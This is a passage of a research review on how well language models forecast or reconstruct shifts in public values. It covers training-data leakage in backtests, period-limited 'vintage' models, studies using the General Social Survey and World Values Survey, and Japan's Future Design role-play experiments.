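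so closing 30% of the gap removes 51% of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie derive this for yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score. Mean absolute error is less sensitive, since closing half the gap only halves it, and this is a reason to prefer it for backtests where some leakage is likely. They also show that leakage helps most on outcomes that were surprising beforehand and widely reported afterwards. Large changes in values fit that description well.

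Zhang and Stadie say a researcher needs a reference from outside the backtest to estimate the effect of leakage. One option is a known training cutoff. If skill without leakage changes smoothly over time, a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff must come from leakage. Another option is a similar model with an earlier cutoff, which shows how performance without leakage changes over the same questions. The comparison model looks more useful for values, because surveys come every year or two, so few results fall close to any cutoff, and an attitude that drifts over decades has no single day on which the answer becomes known.

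Even a model's training cutoff is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt suggested that the cutoff was November, the model produced information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that was announced only that month. According to the paper, the safe limit is the model's release date. Web search needs its own controls, because a page dated 2015 may have been updated in 2022. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, uses a second model to look for later information in the remaining pages, limits data tools to the same date, and blocks the websites used to resolve the questions.

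Swapping labels can catch some memorised answers. Powdthavee and Geiger attached the wrong country names to their statistics, and the models' errors changed by less than a point, which suggests that the models were using the statistics. But when they reversed the most informative statistic, people's own willingness to pay, Claude's error hardly rose, which is surprising if its accuracy depended on that number. A backtest on values could disguise the country and decade in the same way, although a question about marijuana or school prayer would probably reveal them.

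With current models, the only dependable test uses surveys conducted after the model's release. Those surveys can test forecasts a year or two ahead, but forecasting the values of people not yet born requires looking eighteen years ahead.

### Can a modern model write like the past?

Adapting a modern model to an earlier period would be acceptable if its later knowledge had little effect in practice. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this on English prose. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, asked it to continue them in the same style, and used a separate model trained to date texts to judge the results. GPT-4o's continuations looked mostly like twenty-first-century writing, and showing it twenty period examples instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on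 books from 1880 to 1914, matched the real passages closely.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini by continuing its training on about two thousand passages from the period. The date-judging model could no longer tell the fine-tuned model's output from the originals, but human experts could. For a harder test, the researchers picked passages on topics that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one written at the time. They chose the genuine text 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, and the answers of the two unadapted models 10% and 4%. Random guessing would have selected each answer 25% of the time.

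*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a later and much broader benchmark, with 866 questions written from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Depending on the question, a model must supply a missing phrase, a fact known at the time, or a passage that a particular sort of writer might have produced, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. Most answers come from the period texts. The benchmark's two forms of scoring favour different models.

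One form of the test measures the probability a model assigns to the real period answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, ranked first. It picked the right answer on 39.5% of the missing-text questions, against 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. In the other form, the model writes freely and another language model judges the result. The newest commercial models easily scored highest on this form. On the passages that had to fit a particular social setting, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the chat version of Talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90.

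The commercial models have also improved quickly, from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024. Their remaining fault is caricature, such as too many "thees" and overly pious women. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the past with full knowledge of it, which may well be true for classroom use. But such models are unsuitable for a backtest, because a model that imitates 1913 by drawing on the whole twentieth century has already been trained on evidence about 1975, the year it would have to forecast.

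Both studies also measure writing, and a model could imitate the prose of 1910 perfectly and still give the wrong proportions of people for and against votes for women.

### Models whose text stops at a date

A cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch only on text written before the origin date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*, and other researchers have built several.

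| Model | Training text | Amount of text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | Books, 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Mostly books, 1700–1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | Text up to several cutoffs, 1913–1946 | 80 billion |
| Talkie | Books, newspapers, patents, case law and more, before 1931 | 260 billion |

Daniel Göttlich and colleagues, economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, built the Ranke models. They hope to produce research assistants whose knowledge fits the period a historian studies.

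These models are limited mainly by scarce text. The supply of text from 1910 is fixed, and much of what survives is available only through imperfect machine reading of scanned pages. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM, asked several of these models about historical events from before their cutoffs. Talkie's chat version explained 34.5% of the events correctly with the right year, and TypewriterLM at best 6.2%. On a test of common sense, Talkie with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) roughly matched GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion. The test uses modern English, which puts old models at some disadvantage, but Talkie still reasons much worse than a current model.

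The text also comes from a narrow group of people. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's comes from a collection of books in Harvard's library. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn against treating such a model as a person sampled from its period, because only a minority could write, publish and have their work preserved. Few farm labourers and domestic servants in 1930 belonged to that minority, but pollsters later interviewed their grandchildren.

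Later information can leak even into models meant to learn only from text before a cutoff date. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could give information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to library records that dated all of a journal's volumes to its first year. Talkie, which has a cutoff at the end of 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. Such cases were rare, under 1% of the later events that the researchers asked about. But the researchers warn that later social values could leak in without any identifiable fact, and they know of no easy way to detect this.

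Turning the model into a chatbot brings a further risk, because chatbots are usually trained on examples written by modern people or models. According to Willison's (2026) note on *Introducing talkie*, Talkie's makers took their question-and-answer examples from reference works published before 1931. They also used a modern model's feedback in later training, which Luo and colleagues say inevitably brings in modern habits.

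### A test from 1930

A full test on people unborn at the origin date could use Talkie, whose text ends at the close of 1930, to forecast the values of Americans born between 1940 and 1955. The General Social Survey began in 1972, and by 1975 this cohort was aged about 20 to 35, so the forecast can be checked against surveys from the mid-1970s.

The questions have to make sense to a reader in 1930, which rules out questions about nuclear power but leaves the death penalty, sex before marriage and whether a wife should take a paid job. Each survey had about 1,500 respondents, perhaps a third of them in the cohort. With about 500 people, chance can move a figure by about 4 percentage points either way, so forecasters should not expect to be more accurate than that on a single question.

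A baseline is harder to find than a target because modern opinion polling began in the mid-1930s, so there is no 1930 result to carry forward and no trend to extend. But in 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her", and the General Social Survey later asked almost the same thing. Carrying the 1936 result forward to 1975 gives a baseline with six years more information than Talkie has, so a model that beat it would have done well.

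It is also hard to get percentages out of Talkie, because text from before 1931 contains few survey results, and what it says about 1975 is mostly prophecy and fiction, as is today's text about 2080. The Chronologic results suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to each answer instead of conversing with it. But those probabilities describe what writers of 1930 would say, so the researcher still needs a way to project them 45 years forward.

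The researcher then has to decide what to tell the model about the years in between. If the prompt leaves them out, the model has to forecast the Second World War, television, the contraceptive pill and the expansion of universities, as well as their effects on values. The town council with its sea wall is in the same position, because its forecaster has no list of events up to 2080. If Talkie scored poorly, the researcher could not tell whether it had misjudged the young people of 1975 or the world they grew up in.

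If the researcher gives the model a summary of later events, the test measures a conditional forecast. This is a fairer test of whether the model can predict people, but the summary can give away the answer. For example, telling Talkie that Congress banned racial discrimination in employment in 1964 reveals a good deal about what Americans thought of racial discrimination. Even a neutral list of events can give away information, because the person who writes it knows which events turned out to matter.

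It would help if whoever writes the summary did not see the questions and left out laws, elections and anything else that directly records opinion. The researcher could also choose events by a fixed rule from an existing timeline, as Luo and colleagues did when they took 2,344 events from Wikipedia to test their models. Running the test again with a summary of invented events would show whether the real summary made any difference. The Ranke models could also supply the events, since a model with a 1946 cutoff was trained on accounts of the Depression and the war by people who lived through them. Some of the cohort had been born by 1946, so this test would have to include only those born later.

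Talkie also has a twin, a model of the same design trained on modern web text, including text about the 1970s. If the twin cannot reproduce the survey answers of 1975, the models are too weak for the task, and Talkie's failure is little evidence about forecasting. If the twin succeeds and Talkie fails, Talkie probably lacked the necessary information about later decades. If both succeed, the researcher should check Talkie for leakage before concluding that it can forecast values.

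Published tests of this whole design are hard to find. The closest is an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, who turned 12 questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey into unfinished sentences for Talkie to complete. One completion described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable". The researchers used the completions to study how 240 living people think about the past, and did not use Talkie to predict the views of any later generation. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from a past date as a possible use of their model.

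A shorter version may be more practical. Luo and colleagues describe families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2000 could forecast the answers of people who were 18 to 23 in 2024, none of whom had been born by then. Both the model and the baselines would have nearly three decades of published survey results to learn from. The largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so it might still reason too poorly to use those results.

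## How well have language models forecast or reconstructed changes in values?

Researchers have so far run easier tests than the one from 1930. They have filled gaps in old surveys, extended past results by a few years, and asked current models to reproduce changes that happened before the models' training cutoffs. The scores mostly get worse as the task gets closer to what the council needs for 2080.

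### Filling gaps in old surveys

Before Kozlowski and Evans suggested that simulation could be extended to future attitudes, they worked with Hyunku Kwon on *In Silico Sociology* (2024), a forecasting study of political polarization over COVID-19. A new disease is a good subject for a forecast because nobody could survey opinions about it before it appeared, but surveys had already recorded the political outlooks that would shape those opinions. However, most of the people whose reactions were being forecast were already adults, whereas the council has to forecast the preferences of people whose outlooks have not yet formed.

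The General Social Survey asks most of its questions in only one or two years. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model to predict the missing answers. They used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, reducing each answer to yes or no. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers. Each respondent and each survey year also has a list of numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them until the system reproduces the known answers. The system combines the three lists into a probability that a given person would say yes in a given year, and a weighted average over respondents gives the national figure.

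Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding about a tenth of the question-year combinations and comparing its predictions with the real figures.

| Position of the hidden year | Figures predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Between years with known answers | 6,051 | 3.4 points |
| Before every year with known answers | 1,401 | 4.6 points |
| After every year with known answers | 1,406 | 4.9 points |

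Estimating a missing survey result is easier than forecasting a future one because the results on both sides limit what the missing figure can be. If 40% agreed in 2000 and 44% in 2004, the figure for 2002 was probably near 42%, and that estimate doesn't require knowing why opinion changed. But the figure for 2006 could be 46%, 44% or 38%. If opinion reversed in 2003, the 2004 survey would show some of the reversal, but a forecaster working in 2002 would not have that survey.

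Even the last row of the table is not a true backtest, because the system has seen data from the period it predicts. When it predicts the 2010 answers to a question last asked in 1990, it has already learned from the 2010 respondents' answers to other questions. Kim and Lee tested how much the system relies on the numbers representing questions, respondents and years by scrambling one set at a time. They scored how well it told people who agree from people who do not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the questions lowered the score from 0.857 to 0.509, scrambling the respondents lowered it to 0.720, and scrambling the years lowered it only to 0.849. So the system depends on the question and on what it knows about the respondents, and hardly at all on the year. To predict what the residents of 2080 will think of the wall this way, the council would first need their answers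 to other questions.

Simple methods also do well. An ordinary regression on each question's past results was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the language model system, but it could not be used on questions with only one known year. When the nearest known result was at least three years away, the language model system did better, with an average error of 4.7 points compared with 5.4 for the regression.

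Kim and Lee's system estimated opinion in 2019 on busing Black and white children to school together, a question the General Social Survey stopped asking in 1996. The estimate was close to Gallup's result for a similar question that year. The system had learned from General Social Survey answers up to 2021, so this was not a 23-year forecast. When the General Social Survey and another pollster asked the same question in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 points on average. In years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question, the system's estimates differed from other pollsters' results by 12.0 points. Kim and Lee reasonably treat 11.2 points as the best that anyone could expect, but differences that large also make an error of several points hard to notice.

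The system did much worse when Kim and Lee withheld every year of data on a question. Only 17.5% of its predictions came within five points of the real figure, and 34.3% came within ten. This may be their most relevant result, because people in 2080 will have opinions about things that no survey has asked about yet.

The easiest task is to fill in answers that individual respondents skipped, and language models have no clear advantage even there. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the answers to 140 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and filled them in using several methods. They estimated how strongly each answer was associated with political ideology, and counted how often a 95% interval around the estimate contained the true value. Without examples of real respondents, the models' intervals contained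 it 60% to 78% of the time. With ten similar respondents in the prompt, the best model reached 91% on answers deleted at random. A standard statistical method reached 96% with at most a hundredth of the computing power.

Holtdirk and colleagues fault earlier work, including Kim and Lee's, for judging models mainly on how many answers they get right. That score favours a model that always picks the likeliest answer, however much real people's answers differ.

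### Extending a trend to 2024

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, a preprint that Max Ghenis published in February 2026, comes closer to a forecast. Ghenis put past General Social Survey percentages for one question into a prompt and asked the model for a single future figure. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received results up to 2010 and predicted those of 2024. Across 16 questions, its predictions were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for repeating the 2010 figure.

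| Answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the ban on school prayer | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Reject the idea that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Government spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
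| Government spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |

The average obscures how little change the model predicted. Fourteen of the sixteen forecasts are two or three points from the 2010 figure. Across all sixteen, opinion moved a total of 148 points and the forecasts moved 65, or 44% as far. Only the forecasts on marijuana and health spending moved much, and those two account for 20 of the 45 points by which the model beat repeating the last result.

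Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of 16 questions, but marks two as wrong in the results table, which leaves 14. The two are the death penalty and the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years and so had no direction to predict. Each percentage is the share of people giving the more liberal or more trusting answer, and 13 of the 16 rose, so predicting a rise every time would have scored 13.

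Ghenis describes the test as a 14-year forecast, but the model's training text ran to September 2021 and so covered eleven of those years. It could have included a great deal about public opinion up to 2018. Surprisingly, this hardly improved the forecasts. In 2018, 56% of respondents already said that the government spent too little on racial issues, yet the model forecast 37% for 2024. It seems to have taken the last number in the prompt and adjusted it slightly. This makes leakage a smaller worry than it first appears, but it also weakens the test as evidence that the model can predict how values change.

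The survey also moved from interviewers to the web between the two dates, so the change in method may explain part of the change in answers. Ghenis acknowledges this but does not adjust for it because NORC has not published an adjustment. Another complication is that the sixteen questions leave out one that the preprint lists among its variables, on whether sexual relations between people of the same sex are wrong.

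In a separate test, GPT-4o forecast the 2024 result for that question and was far off. Its training text ended in October 2023, before NORC ran the survey between April and December 2024. The prompt gave six past results for the share saying that such relations are "not wrong at all", ending with 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%, but the survey result was 54.7%, a miss of 14 points. Repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by 7 points, and a straight line fitted to the six figures gives about 61%, which would have missed by about 6. On marijuana, the only other question in this test, GPT-4o forecast 73%, with a range of 70% to 76%, and the result was 68.5%. Neither range included the survey result.

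Survey method probably does not explain the fall, because most people answered online both in 2022, when the figure was 61%, and in 2024, when it was 55%. The share fell at every age, from 79% in 2021 to 69% in 2024 among people aged 18 to 29, and from 53% to 45% among those over 65. Many guesses about future generations are based on the assumption that each generation keeps its views for life. The young remained far more accepting than the old, so a forecaster who assumed this would have predicted a rise as older people died. A forecaster who assumed a general conservative backlash would also have been wrong, because support for legal abortion rose from 56% to 60% over the same three years.

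Ghenis also tested the model's ranges on 17 questions, forecasting from 2021 to 2024. Its 80% ranges contained the result for 10 of them (59%). To correct this, Ghenis widened the ranges by 21%, the amount that best fitted the 2024 results, so a new survey would be needed to show that the correction works.

The preprint then applies the wider ranges to 2030, 2050 and 2100, with some odd results. The 2050 range for marijuana runs from 57% to 103%. For five of the seven questions, the 2100 range is no wider than the 2050 range, even though 2100 is 50 years further away. The 2030 forecast for same-sex relations is 66%, with a range that starts at 57%, two points above the figure observed in 2024.

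### Reconstructing twenty years of change in forty countries

In a much larger study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked current models about the past. They used the World Values Survey, which is repeated in the same countries every few years. Political scientists often summarise its results on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which has two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, obedience and abortion. The other runs from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression and draws on questions about trust, homosexuality and signing petitions. Each round of the survey gives a country a position on the map, so a change in its values appears as movement between rounds.

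The study covers 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between 1999 and 2023. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. The prompt named a country, and in one version a year, then asked what share of adults there would choose each answer. This approach did best in the comparison of methods that Anthis and colleagues describe, so it was a fair test of the models. The researchers asked every question ten times and averaged the replies.

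The models were good at placing countries in the present. On a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, they put countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed position. When the prompt did not name the country, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62. The largest errors were mostly in East and Southeast Asia, with Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the five worst.

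Daryani and colleagues then checked whether these undated placements were out of date. For each of the 36 countries that had clearly moved, they found the survey closest to each model's answer. On average, that survey was older than the country's latest one by 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

The figure of "seven years behind" is unreliable because the measured lag cannot go below zero. No survey is later than the latest, so a model with random errors would also appear to lag. Random errors matter here because a typical placement error is as large as the distance that many of these countries move in a decade. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three surveys and 14 have four, so picking a survey at random for each country would select the latest one 30% of the time. Claude's answer was closest to the latest survey for 36% of countries, which is hardly better than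 chance, and Gemini's for 56%. Averaged over the countries, though, each model's answers fitted the latest survey best and older ones progressively worse, which is firmer evidence that the models' picture is fairly recent.

The results on movement are more robust. When the prompt named each survey year in turn, the models moved 83% to 92% of countries in roughly the right direction (within 90 degrees of the real movement). The simulated movements were too small, however. Among the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median ratio of simulated to real distance was 45% for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT and 68% for Qwen. The ratios were higher across all 36 countries, from 61% to 90%, but many of those countries changed direction along the way, which makes comparing their start and end points less meaningful. The four countries that had barely changed (Russia, Colombia,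 the Philippines and Cyprus) moved more in every model's answers than in the surveys.

Nearly all of the countries became more secular and more self-expressive, so a model could get the direction right by pushing everyone the same way. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling. They measured how well each of a model's steps, from one survey to the next, pointed in the same direction as the country's real step. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Then they matched the model's steps with the wrong periods and measured again:

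timing signal = average cosine in the true order − average cosine after shuffling

Suppose a country became more secular between 2005 and 2012, and more self-expressive between 2012 and 2017. A model that reproduces both changes scores 1 when they are in the true order and 0 when they are swapped. A model that predicts equal shifts toward secular and self-expressive values in both periods is 45 degrees off each time, so it scores 0.71 in either order. That agreement looks high, but the model's timing signal, the difference between its scores in the two orders, is zero.

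In the real data, most of the agreement remained after shuffling. Average agreement fell from 0.40 to 0.28 for Gemini, from 0.35 to 0.27 for Claude, and from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT, and stayed at 0.26 for Qwen. Most countries had only two steps, so there was little to shuffle. The signal was larger among the 14 countries with three steps, where three of the four models showed one, but only Gemini's persisted in every version of the analysis.

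The study also covers six countries whose values reversed direction: Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each gives 24 cases. To reproduce a reversal, a model's path had to turn by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and travel at least half the real distance around the turn. Seven cases met the first condition, and four met both: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance. Seven sharp turns is no better than chance, since steps in random directions would turn that sharply a third of the time, or in about eight of the 24 cases.

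The survey record is itself an imperfect standard, because half of the 40 countries followed paths too unclear to call steady, stable or reversing, and the map reduces a country's values to two numbers. Still, other researchers have reached similar results on more data. *ChronoCulture* (2026) is a benchmark of 10,360 pairs of survey results from different dates, drawn from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme and covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The six models tested often predicted a country's attitudes at one date but did not reliably capture the change between dates. For Canada, one of the ten countries that moved steadily in the study by Daryani and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave much the same spread of answers for 1999 as for 2022, although real answers had shifted.

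### Why failure counts when the answers were available

The World Values Survey results were public, and researchers had written about them at length, long before developers trained these four models. Any leakage from that text should have raised the models' backtest scores, which makes a good score hard to trust but a bad one more credible. The models still recovered only about half of the movement and few of the reversals, so they are unlikely to do better at forecasting changes that their training data doesn't cover.

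Daryani and colleagues caution that the models' parameters may contain the history even if a prompt that only names a year does not retrieve it. A longer prompt, or a model that could look up old surveys, might recover more of it. Their prompts also supplied no past figures, while Ghenis gave the model a series to extend. Reconstructing 2005 is a different skill from forecasting 2050, so a model could in principle be poor at one and adequate at the other.

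These results don't support using a prompt such as "You are a resident of 2080", which also only names a date. Naming past dates moved the models' answers only part of the way toward the values of those dates, even though the models had plenty of text from then and have none from 2080.

### Fast changes and ageing personas

Newer information does not always make forecasts more accurate. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares predictions that nine model set-ups made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign with five polls taken between July and October. The prompt asked what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine set-ups overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median forecast was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo went above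 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and less consistent. Models with internet access were not reliably more accurate than the same models without it, even though published polls were available online.

A candidate's popularity is not a value, and it can change in a week. The comparison is also flawed because the models predicted the views of voters in an exit poll, while three of the five polls covered all adults. That could explain a few points of difference, but hardly twenty or thirty.

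In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short description of each person from that person's survey answers about privacy, then used the descriptions to predict answers to a different survey. This worked for surveys a few years apart, but less well for surveys nearly a decade apart. They attributed the decline to changes in technology and in people's attitudes.

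Kim and Lee, by contrast, found only a small loss of accuracy when the nearest known answer was eight or more years away. The results probably differ because their system had fresh answers to other questions from the people whose views it predicted, while the privacy personas described people as they had been years earlier. A simulation of 2080 would also rely on outdated information, with a much longer gap.

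### Where the results agree

Language models usually get the broad direction of change right. This is a modest achievement for the period since 2000, because most of the measured attitudes moved in the same direction, and the models may become less accurate if that stops.

The models also tend to understate how far opinion moves. The forecasts in the 16-question test captured 44% of the real movement, and the reconstructions of steadily changing countries captured 45% to 68%. These results are surprisingly close given that the models, prompts and surveys differed. Understating movement can be reasonable in a forecast. If a figure is equally likely to rise ten points or stay the same, forecasting a five-point rise gives the smallest expected squared error, even though it understates the movement if the figure rises. This doesn't justify the understatement in the reconstructions, because the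 movement had already happened.

Doubling the change a model predicts would not reliably correct for this. It would have improved the forecast for abortion but worsened the one for the death penalty, where the predicted change was in the wrong direction. It would also have increased the models' error for the four countries that barely changed, and raised GPT-4o's forecast on same-sex relations from 69% to 76%. Over fifty years, most attitudes have time to reverse at least once. The models usually miss reversals, and extending the predicted trend makes those errors larger.

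None of these studies has scored a forecast for people born after its origin date. The youngest adults in the 2024 General Social Survey were about four years old in 2010. The reconstructions have no origin date, because the models' training text covers the whole period. The busing question comes closest, because the youngest adults in Gallup's 2019 poll were born after the General Social Survey last asked it. But they were perhaps one in twelve of the adults polled, their answers were not scored separately, and the system had already learned from other answers by people their age.

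Ghenis's long-range forecasts include people who had not been born when the preprint appeared, who make up some of the adults of 2050 and most of those of 2100. Ghenis describes the figures as registered predictions to be checked later, not as reliable projections. No survey of adults can include anyone born after February 2026 until 2044.

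## What does agreement with human role-players show?

In Japan, towns and companies hold meetings in which some participants speak for later generations by playing citizens of 2050 or 2060. If a language model prompted as a resident of 2080 gave much the same answers as these role-players, the council might take this as a sign that its simulation works. The strength of this evidence depends on how well people can speak for future generations.

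### How Future Design works

The practice, which its organisers call Future Design, began in the early 2010s. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo's *Future design* (2025) reviews a decade of studies and describes the aim as a society for which future generations will be grateful. The main tool is the "imaginary future generation", in which some participants imagine travelling to a stated year without growing older, describe the society they find there, and work out what people today would have to choose to reach it.

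A full workshop has three stages. Participants first discuss the problem as themselves. Next they consider which decisions by earlier generations they are grateful for and which they criticise, and imagine how things would have gone if people had chosen differently. Then they take on the future role. According to Saijo, people who have done the second stage do better in the third. In Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, participants also put on a *happi*, a short festival coat, whenever they speak as future people.

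### The first experiment

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea with 180 students at a Japanese university. Each group of three stood for a generation, and five successive generations made up a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one it chose. Option A paid the first group 3,600 yen and option B paid it 2,700. If a group chose A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, but if it chose B, they stayed the same.

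| Generation | Payment if every group takes A (yen) | Payment if every group takes B (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although that member's own pay still came out of the present group's money. These groups chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups in the other five chains. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent. But the difference also appears between whole chains, where those with representatives chose B two to five times each and those without chose it zero to three times.

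The representatives influenced the others as well. Among the ordinary members of groups with a representative, 54% ended up favouring B, compared with 28% in groups without one. The effect came almost entirely from groups in which at least one member had scored as self-interested on a questionnaire. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose B, while 13 of the 21 with a representative did.

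Kamijo and colleagues worry that students taking instructions from professors may have felt pressure to do what the experimenters hoped for, so the true effect may be smaller. Even so, about 30% of the representatives ended up supporting the option that hurt the people they represented.

### Later trials and the town of Yahaba

Saijo recounts that the result did not hold at first when researchers repeated the game in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where groups chose B about 30% of the time whether or not they had a representative. The researchers changed the procedure so that everyone began by playing the next generation and saying which option they would want the present generation to take. They then returned to their own role and chose again, with a vote if the two answers differed. The share choosing B rose above 80%.

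A version in Nepal produced its main effect without role-play. When groups knew that their reasons would be passed on to later generations, the share choosing the sustainable option rose from 64% to 85%. So people can become more generous to later generations even when no one plays the part of a future person.

Yahaba was the first town to use the method for real decisions. In 2015 it had to write a long-term vision for the Japanese government, and over six months two groups of citizens represented the present generation while two others played residents of 2060. Hara and colleagues published the main study of these meetings in 2019. RIETI's *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)* (2023), an article from a Japanese economic research institute, reports that the plan all four groups finally agreed on contained more than half of the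 measures the future groups had proposed.

Saijo also reports that the present-day groups mostly projected current problems forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes, while the future groups proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to the writer Kenji Miyazawa, who had climbed it. The same citizens later discussed the water supply and recommended higher water rates, which the town introduced. With only four groups, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the role from the effect of who was in each group.

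A second exercise, in early 2017, had 26 residents play both roles in turn. They discussed public housing and facilities first as themselves and a month later as citizens of 2050, and filled in a questionnaire each time. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the town's population was a serious problem rose from 4.00 to 4.48, while the figure for welfare fell from 4.62 to 4.39. Agreement that Yahaba would probably be a comfortable place to live in 2050 rose from 3.72 to 4.00, and reached 4.22 after a third session in which people could speak from either standpoint. That last question is a forecast, and people grew more optimistic about it without learning anything new about 2050 itself. (Only 20 of the 26 completed the third questionnaire, so a change in who answered may explain part of the rise.)

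In 2023, 20 officials from nine divisions of Yahaba's town hall also used the method to review the town's urban development plan. Half of the groups acted as the present generation and half as the future one. RIETI notes that the future groups described the town of 2050 in more detail and dealt more directly with the shortage of farm labour. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) reports a further experiment with municipal policymakers.

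### What the experiments measured

All of these studies measured what living people chose, proposed or thought after somebody had taken the future role. None compared a role-player's statements with the views of the people represented. In the laboratory game there was nothing to test, because everyone knew that later groups wanted more money. The council's problem is harder because it doesn't know whether the residents of 2080 will want a wall, a beach or a subsidy to move inland.

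Saijo contrasts Future Design with mechanism design, the branch of economics that takes people's preferences as given and looks for rules that lead to good results. Future Design aims to change the preferences of the present generation, so that people take pleasure in benefiting their successors even when they end up worse off themselves. Accuracy was never the purpose of the role-playing, and a role-player could do this very well while being quite wrong about what those successors will want.

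The same gap affects judgements about who plays the role best. In *Future Design*, a blog post for the United Nations University, Saijo (2025) writes that older people often excel as imaginary future persons. Young participants tended to picture flying cars and gadgets, while older ones produced fuller and more creative visions of society, perhaps because they did not expect to be there. He makes clear that this is his own impression from many workshops, not the result of a controlled study. He also judges the visions by their creativity. Only the young participants' answers could be compared with their own later views, since a person who was 20 in 2025 will be 45 in 2050.

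### Are living people good judges of later preferences?

Psychologists and economists have studied the simpler question of how well people predict their own future wants. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. In one experiment they cite, office workers ordered a snack for the following week, and those who were hungry when they ordered were more likely to choose something unhealthy.

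They write the bias as a formula. Suppose a person is now in state *s′*, will later be in state *s*, and would then get satisfaction *u(c, s)* from an option *c*. The person's prediction is

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 (a perfect prediction) and 1 (a person who assumes that nothing will change). Say that today's resident would rate a restored marsh at 20 out of 100, and would rate it at 80 after living beside one for decades. With an α of 0.5, the resident predicts 50.

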